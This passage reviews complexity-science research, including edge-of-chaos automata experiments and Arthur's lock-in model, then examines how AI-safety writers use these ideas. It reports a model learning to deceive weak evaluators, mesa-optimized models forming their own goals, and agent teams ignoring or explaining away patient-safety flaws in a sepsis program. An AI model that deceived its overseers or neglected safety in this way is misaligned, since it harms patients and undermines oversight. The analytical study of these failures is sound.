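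The physicist Norman Packard tested whether evolution would produce rules near these transitions. His automata were rings of cells, and each cell's next state depended on its own state and those of three neighbours on each side. That makes 2⁷ = 128 possible neighbourhoods, so 128 digits specify a rule. The task was to decide whether a ring began with more 1s than 0s, and to turn every cell into the majority digit. This is hard because each cell responds only to its own neighbourhood, not to the whole ring. Packard started with rules spread evenly across all values of λ and used a genetic algorithm to breed better ones. After 100 generations most of the rules were near λ = 0.24 or λ = 0.83, and he took this as evidence that evolution selects rules near the edge of chaos.

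Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993), in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*, ran a similar experiment and got a very different result. They evolved populations of 100 rules on rings of 149 cells, tested each rule on 300 starting patterns per generation, and repeated the process 30 times. At the end, no rules remained in the regions where Packard's had gathered. Their distribution had two peaks, at about 0.43 and 0.57.

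Mitchell and colleagues argue that the rules stayed near λ = 0.5 because of the task. Swapping all the 0s and 1s in the starting pattern also swaps the correct answer, so a good rule should treat the digits about equally. A rule whose table is mostly 0s will wrongly erase 1s from some rings where 1s are the majority. A rule with λ of exactly 0.5, which three other researchers had designed by hand for a different purpose, scored about 0.98 out of 1. The best evolved rules scored no more than 0.95.

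The researchers could not obtain all of Packard's settings, but small changes to their own made no important difference. Their result removes the main experimental support for the idea that evolution leads systems toward the edge of chaos. It doesn't refute the idea in general, because a task that requires λ near 0.5 is a poor test of it. Even so, some writers now apply the phrase "edge of chaos" to AI agents.

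### Arthur: small events and increasing returns

W. Brian Arthur, who led the economics programme that Citicorp paid for, described a mechanism that could make the effects of an accident permanent. Economists usually assume diminishing returns. For example, Norway has a limited number of good sites for hydroelectric dams, so hydropower becomes more expensive as its use grows, and other sources keep a share of the market. But some technologies become more attractive as more people adopt them. Arthur worked out the consequences in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). As he recalls in *Increasing Returns*, four leading journals rejected the work over six years before the *Economic Journal* published it in 1989.

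Suppose that buyers arrive one at a time and choose permanently between technologies A and B. Half of them value A at 10 and B at 8 when neither has any users. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value, so these buyers choose B only if it leads A by more than 20 adopters. The other half have the opposite tastes and choose A only if it leads B by more than 20.

At first all buyers follow their own tastes. They arrive in random order, so the lead goes up and down like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses. Eventually one technology gets 21 buyers ahead. This takes 441 buyers on average, if indifferent buyers stay with their favourite. From then on everyone chooses the leader, which puts it further ahead. This is called *lock-in*. An economist who knew every buyer's tastes could predict that one technology would take over, but not which.

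The better option does not always win. Suppose the buyers who prefer B value it at 11 instead of 10. They now keep choosing B until A leads by more than 30, so A needs a lead of 31 to win, while B still needs 21. The chance that A wins is 21/(21 + 31), or about 40 per cent, even though buyers would on average be better off if everyone used B, which has an average starting value of 9.5 against 9 for A. A small subsidy cannot reverse the result later. Once A is 500 ahead, a subsidy for B would have to exceed 47 to win over even the buyers who prefer B.

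In Arthur's original model, each technology tends towards half the market under constant or diminishing returns, whatever order adopters arrive in. His historical examples involved increasing returns. He thought that steam cars might have been as good as petrol cars with as much development, and that petrol gained its decisive lead between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better. The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard, whose layout reduced jamming in early typewriters and survived long after jamming stopped being a problem.

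Arthur studied prediction in the El Farol problem, which he named after a bar in Santa Fe. Each of a hundred people wants to go there on Thursday only if they expect no more than 60 to turn up. A forecast that everyone shares will be wrong, because if they all expect an empty bar, they will fill it. Arthur gave each person several rules of thumb and had them use whichever had recently predicted best. *Inductive Reasoning, Bounded Rationality and the Bar Problem* (1994) reports that individual beliefs never settle down, although the group as a whole reaches a stable pattern.

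### The dispute over harmful lock-in

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, accept that early choices affect later ones but deny that this often does avoidable harm. The chosen path is sometimes as good as any other, and sometimes turns out badly in a way nobody could have foreseen. They count lock-in as a market failure only if people could have recognised and achieved something better, and they argue that such cases are hard to find.

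Part of their argument is that Arthur's model leaves out owners. The owner of the better technology can subsidise early users and recover the money later. They apply this to an example of Arthur's in which technology A starts ahead but B becomes better once enough people adopt it. With 100 adopters, A's owner could profitably spend up to 1,450 on attracting them and B's owner up to 2,090, so B's owner can outbid A's.

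They also re-examine the contest between two home video formats, Betamax and VHS, which people often cite as a victory for the worse product. Betamax had the American market almost to itself for about two years. But VHS used a larger cassette that could record for longer, and it was outselling Betamax within months of its American launch. On this account, Betamax lost despite its early lead because buyers preferred VHS, which is close to the opposite of lock-in.

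Paul David, the economic historian who made QWERTY famous, replied in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* (2000). He and Arthur had used "lock-in" to mean that a system cannot leave a stable state, good or bad, without an outside shock. David objects that his critics count a case as serious only if everyone would gain from switching, even after paying all the costs. Sensible people would already have switched in such cases, so the definition makes serious cases rare from the start. It also ignores switching costs that a different early choice would have avoided. In the example above, buyers stuck with A might correctly decide that moving to B is too expensive, but they would still have been better off starting with B.

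David's reply succeeds on the definition, but it doesn't supply the missing cases. Later research on QWERTY mostly supports the claim that history mattered. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, finds strong evidence that specific historical circumstances shaped the keyboard's development. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, attribute the layout to creative design and a competitive strategy, so it may not have begun as a "small accident". Douglas Puffert's history of railway gauges suggests something similar. According to a review that Klein (2010) quotes in *Lock-In, Path Dependence, and Efficiency*, railway builders understood that an early lead would reinforce itself and tried to lock in the gauge they preferred. There is much better evidence that early choices can last than that they leave everyone with something worse.

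### Telling the explanations apart

The four men differed partly in emphasis. Gell-Mann's schemata compete, as Holland's rules do, and Kauffman expected selection to work on the order that self-organization provides. In a particular case, though, researchers can sometimes test how much each source contributes. They can test for selection by removing it and seeing whether the pattern remains, and for accident by rerunning the process many times under the same conditions and seeing whether the result changes.

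The cellular automata experiment included both tests. In one set of 30 runs, Mitchell and colleagues chose the surviving rules at random instead of by performance. The rules still gathered around λ = 0.5, and had largely done so by the tenth generation. Most possible rules have a λ near 0.5, because a random table of 128 digits has 64 1s on average and very rarely has as few as 32. This part of the pattern arises without selection, and resembles Kauffman's order for free.

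The separate peaks at 0.43 and 0.57 appeared only when the better rules survived. Those rules detected large blocks of one digit and expanded them, which is easier for a rule that leans slightly towards the other digit. Selection therefore explains why there were two peaks. But which peak a single run reached was an accident of which successful rules appeared early, and the population then stayed there. Of the 30 runs, 14 ended at the lower peak and 16 at the higher.

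Outside a computer, it is harder to remove selection or repeat history. Biologists can compare a real gene network with random networks that have the same number of genes and connections. If the real one is no more orderly, there is no extra order for selection to explain. Economic historians can look for regions that adopted the same technology separately under similar conditions. If those regions settled on different standards, local accidents become a more plausible explanation. Biologists have only one case to study for the handedness of life's molecules. If they found life elsewhere that arose independently and used the opposite form, they would know that handedness could have gone the other way on Earth, but finding the same form would leave the question open.

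## What AI-safety writers borrowed, and whether it explains anything

AI researchers can retrain a model or remove one agent from a group as often as they can afford to, whereas nobody can rerun the origin of life. Most of the AI-safety writers who first drew on complexity science used it to argue that AI systems will be hard to predict and control, and to suggest responses, rather than to design experiments like these.

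### The borrowers' case

In 2022, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argued that deep learning has several hallmarks of complex systems. In deep learning, a neural network learns by adjusting the strengths, or weights, of the connections between many simple units. The network spreads its functions over these units, which have many weak, nonlinear connections. It organizes itself, in the sense that its content develops through training without a programmer specifying it. Some models also adapt, such as by learning a new task from a few examples.

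Hendrycks and Woodside then applied some general lessons about systems to AI. One is that the parts of a system often put their own goals first, as when a department gains power and uses the company to serve its own goals. They likened this to mesa-optimization, in which a trained model acquires an objective that may differ from the one its developers intended. Another is that nobody can tell from a system's structure how it will fail, so they concluded that researchers should not expect to find a flawless solution just by thinking hard. They also treated the AI-safety field as a complex system and advised it to diversify across many lines of research.

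*Complex Systems for AI Safety*, a section of Hendrycks's later textbook, gives a good example of how people adapt to a rule. Around 1900, Argentina taxed bachelors but exempted men who could prove that a woman had refused to marry them. Some bachelors therefore paid women to say they had refused.

Jacob Steinhardt, whose lab Hendrycks had worked in as a doctoral student, went further in 2023 and called neural networks complex adaptive systems. He listed examples, generated with the language model GPT-4, of attempts at control that had backfired, such as new highways that attract enough drivers to make congestion worse. Most of these were single attempts, though, and a government that keeps adjusting a policy can learn from its mistakes even if the system is complex.

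Steinhardt's most specific advice was about the people or programs that judge a model's answers during training. He argued that developers should not start with evaluators that are easy to fool and improve them gradually, because the model could learn to deceive the weak ones and then keep pace as they improve. He compared this to low doses of antibiotics, which are dangerous because the surviving bacteria can evolve resistance. He also advised developers to avoid feedback loops that rapidly increase a model's abilities, and to train models to stop pursuing a goal after a certain point. He favoured using a variety of models, so that if one acquired bad goals the others might stop it, but acknowledged that competition among AI systems with different goals might make the whole group behave worse.

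*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) argues that regulators should be able to act early and on a large scale, should keep adapting their rules to new information, and should not wait for conclusive evidence when harm could spread quickly. The last principle rests on comparing how fast harm grows with how fast the cost of safeguards grows. If a fault in an automated trading tool reaches three times as many firms each week, a four-week delay multiplies the number of affected firms by 3⁴, or 81, while the cost of extra safeguards may rise by only about the same amount each week. The argument works if the harm does multiply, which regulators have to judge case by case. Kolt and colleagues suggest looking at how closely an AI system is connected to other systems.

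Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that AI agents, programs that can carry out tasks on their own and communicate with one another, can form an unsafe system even when each agent is safe individually. In a speculative epilogue, they imagine groups of agents operating at the edge of chaos, where a local attack could spread through the whole network and a clumsy defence could make the group either chaotic or too rigid. They recommend defences that monitor the agents and adapt while the system is running.

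The epilogue starts from the edge of chaos, although Mitchell and colleagues got a very different result when they repeated the main experiment behind that idea. The epilogue also gives no way to tell how close a group of agents is to the edge. One possible measure, suggested by Kauffman's networks, is whether a change in one agent directly causes, on average, more or less than one further change among the others.

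### Where the ideas came from

Little of this came directly from Holland, Gell-Mann, Kauffman or Arthur. Hendrycks and Woodside took most of their lessons from *The Systems Bible*, a humorous book of maxims about why systems fail. John Gall, a paediatrician, first published it in 1975 under another title. Steinhardt also cites Gall, including for the claim that large working systems usually grow out of small working ones. Simon had made a similar point with his parable of the watchmakers.

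Kolt and colleagues' paper cites none of the four founders in its 180 references, but it does cite Simon's definition of a complex system and Anderson's "More Is Different". Its general account of complex systems relies partly on two introductory books, one by John Miller and Scott Page and the other by Holland's collaborator Melanie Mitchell. Hendrycks's textbook recommends Miller and Page, along with Gell-Mann. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite Kauffman and Langton directly.

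Steinhardt suggests that if AI writing assistants make one style of prose easier to produce than others, that style could come to dominate. Later models would then learn from text in that style, which would strengthen its advantage. This is very similar to Arthur's account of lock-in, but Steinhardt doesn't mention Arthur.

| Idea | Santa Fe source, if any | AI-safety text | Direct citation? |
|---|---|---|---|
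| Parts of a system pursue their own goals | None (from Gall) | Hendrycks and Woodside | Yes, of Gall |
| Large working systems grow from small ones | None (from Gall) | Hendrycks and Woodside; Steinhardt | Yes, of Gall |
| "More is different" | None (Anderson's paper predates the institute) | Kolt and colleagues; Steinhardt | Yes in Kolt; Steinhardt only uses the phrase |
| General traits of complex systems | The founders' work, through later introductions | Kolt and colleagues | No, second-hand |
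| Edge of chaos | Kauffman and Langton | Schroeder de Witt and colleagues | Yes |
| An early lead that reinforces itself | Arthur's work is similar | Steinhardt | No |

Some of the tradition's more precise ideas, including Holland's tags, his method of assigning credit to rules, and Gell-Mann's effective complexity, do not appear in the arguments described above. Other people interested in AI safety may well use them. For example, a commenter on the forum post *On Complexity Science* suggests using deep learning to build richer artificial ecologies than Holland could with Echo.

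### Does "emergence" explain anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, objected to the word "emergence" in *The Futility of Emergence* (2007). He points out that the usual definition covers everything larger than a quark. He argues that people who call intelligence emergent feel they have explained it, but can't predict anything they couldn't predict before. He accepts the verb "emerges" when a specific model comes with it, as when quantum electrodynamics describes how chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms. He suggests deleting "emergent" from a sentence to see whether the meaning changes.

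Some AI-safety writers' claims do badly by this standard. Hendrycks and Woodside wrote that systems theory predicted mesa-optimization decades in advance. But Gall's maxim fits any organization whose parts pursue their own goals, and it can't be used to predict which trained models will acquire their own objectives or what those objectives will be.

Steinhardt's advice about evaluators is stronger because it includes a mechanism: training rewards each small improvement in deception that is enough to fool the current evaluators. Researchers could test the advice by training one model under gradually improving oversight and another under strict oversight from the start. But the argument doesn't depend on calling the network a complex adaptive system.

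Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, has doubts about the whole field. He discussed them with Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In their written dialogue, *Complex systems research as a field (and its relevance to AI Alignment)* (2023), he recalls spending a lot of time on work from Santa Fe and similar research, and concluding that the researchers "weren't really saying anything". He thinks a field needs shared methods, such as experiment or proof, to settle questions and move on, and that interdisciplinary work often lacks them.

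Ammann agrees that some work under the label is hollow, but argues that the better research shares methods from physics, network science and the mathematics of systems that change over time. She also thinks this research is better at explaining behaviour that depends on an agent's surroundings, which researchers can miss if they hold the surroundings fixed and look only inside the agent.

Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute have since set a standard close to Yudkowsky's. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) object to many AI researchers' use of "emergence" for abilities that large language models have and smaller ones lack. In three-digit addition, for example, a model with 6 billion weights got 1 per cent of the answers right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

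Such jumps may partly depend on how researchers score the answers. Suppose each answer has three digits and counts only if all three are right. If a model has a chance p of getting each digit right, independently of the others, its score will be p³. The three scores above would then correspond to chances of about 22, 43 and 93 per cent per digit. These rise fairly steadily with each doubling of the model's size, so the jump largely disappears.

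Krakauer and colleagues count something as emergent only if it allows a new, shorter description of the system that still predicts what the system will do. They do not require it to appear suddenly. Engineers, for example, can use properties such as pressure to predict how water will flow, without tracking any molecules. To show that a language model's ability is emergent, researchers would have to find a comparable simplification inside the network that explains the ability. This criterion partly supplies the definition that Holland's account lacked.

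Krakauer and colleagues are especially cautious about claims of emergence in trained systems. The electrical properties of quartz arise from large numbers of simple atoms that nobody designed for the purpose. A language model, by contrast, takes in vast amounts of human text, and training adjusts each of its weights, so an impressive ability may simply reflect what went in. "Self-organization" is also a questionable name for what happens in training, because Kauffman used the term for order that arises without selection, and training is much more like selection.

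Some of the most promising evidence for emergence in language models that Krakauer and colleagues discuss comes from a small network that other researchers trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers found a representation of the board inside the network, though nobody had described the board to it. But another study concluded that this representation was a large collection of rules of thumb, not a compact model, and there was only weak evidence that the network used it to choose legal moves. Krakauer and colleagues consider the case for emergence suggestive but incomplete. Because they judge emergence by what happens inside the network, better test scores alone could not complete the case.

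### Does the analogy hold?

Steinhardt anticipated the objection that the units of a neural network, unlike people, animals and firms, are not adaptive agents. One of his two replies was that groups of units might become agents. He compared such groups to a compulsion in a person with obsessive-compulsive disorder, which can seem to defend itself by producing reasons to give in to it. This may be possible, but he gave no example from an artificial network.

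His other reply is that a network interacts with users and other programs, which do adapt. This is more convincing, though it makes the network one part of a complex adaptive system instead of a complete one. The Santa Fe Institute has taken an interest in such combinations. Its *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* (2026) reports that a working group partly funded by Google met that September to discuss whether humans and AI might combine the way separate organisms sometimes have in evolution.

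The analogy is closer for groups of AI agents. Each agent receives messages, acts, and can change its behaviour based on what it remembers, even if its weights stay the same. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 such agents play a naming game. In each round, two agents chosen at random each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents could remember only their last five rounds, and nobody told them they belonged to a group. Every group still came to use a single letter, and the result also held for groups of up to 200.

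The groups settled on some letters more often than others. To find out why, the researchers ran a version with only two letters, Q and M. Agents running on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 per cent of the time when they had no memories, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance, but the groups tended to settle on M.

The researchers found that this bias began in the third round. An agent that had played M against a partner's Q in the first round, and Q against a partner's M in the second, chose M next 84.8 per cent of the time. An agent with the opposite history chose Q only 45.1 per cent of the time, though without a bias the two figures would be the same. Agents nearly always stuck with a letter that had just worked, so the small preference for M reinforced itself until everyone used it.

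Ashery and colleagues describe this as a collective bias among agents that have no individual bias. The agents are individually unbiased when they have no memories, but each already had a lopsided response to certain histories, which testers can find by giving a single agent made-up memories. The group adds a feedback loop that turns a slight preference into unanimity. This is the kind of specific model that Yudkowsky asked for.

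The researchers also tested how firmly a group was locked in, by adding agents that always used the other letter. Depending on the model and the letter, these agents had to make up from 2 to 67 per cent of the group to convert the rest. One model's groups abandoned the weaker letter even without these agents. The agents in each group all ran on the same model and met at random, so the results may not carry over to more varied groups.

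Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave agents a more practical job. In one task, the agents had to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, which would be fatal if missed. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The researchers had made sure that no program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 to meet the first target. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the average would be at least $1,445.

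Either a single agent wrote the whole program, or a manager divided the work among eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and no more than about 5 for the other two. On a different task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so more capable models do not always have larger gaps.

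Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the finished program was safe. If they noticed a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else. Developers often want agents to stick to their assigned jobs, but here doing so meant nobody took charge of the patients' safety. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements and give one programmer the authority to fix any part of the program.

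These results support Ammann's point about surroundings, because the same model behaved differently alone and in a team. The failure is also emergent in the broad sense, but diffusion of responsibility explains it. Srinivasan and colleagues took that idea from social science, including research on bystanders and on the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. Their remedy gives the team some central control, unlike Holland's example of New York's food supply, which works without it.
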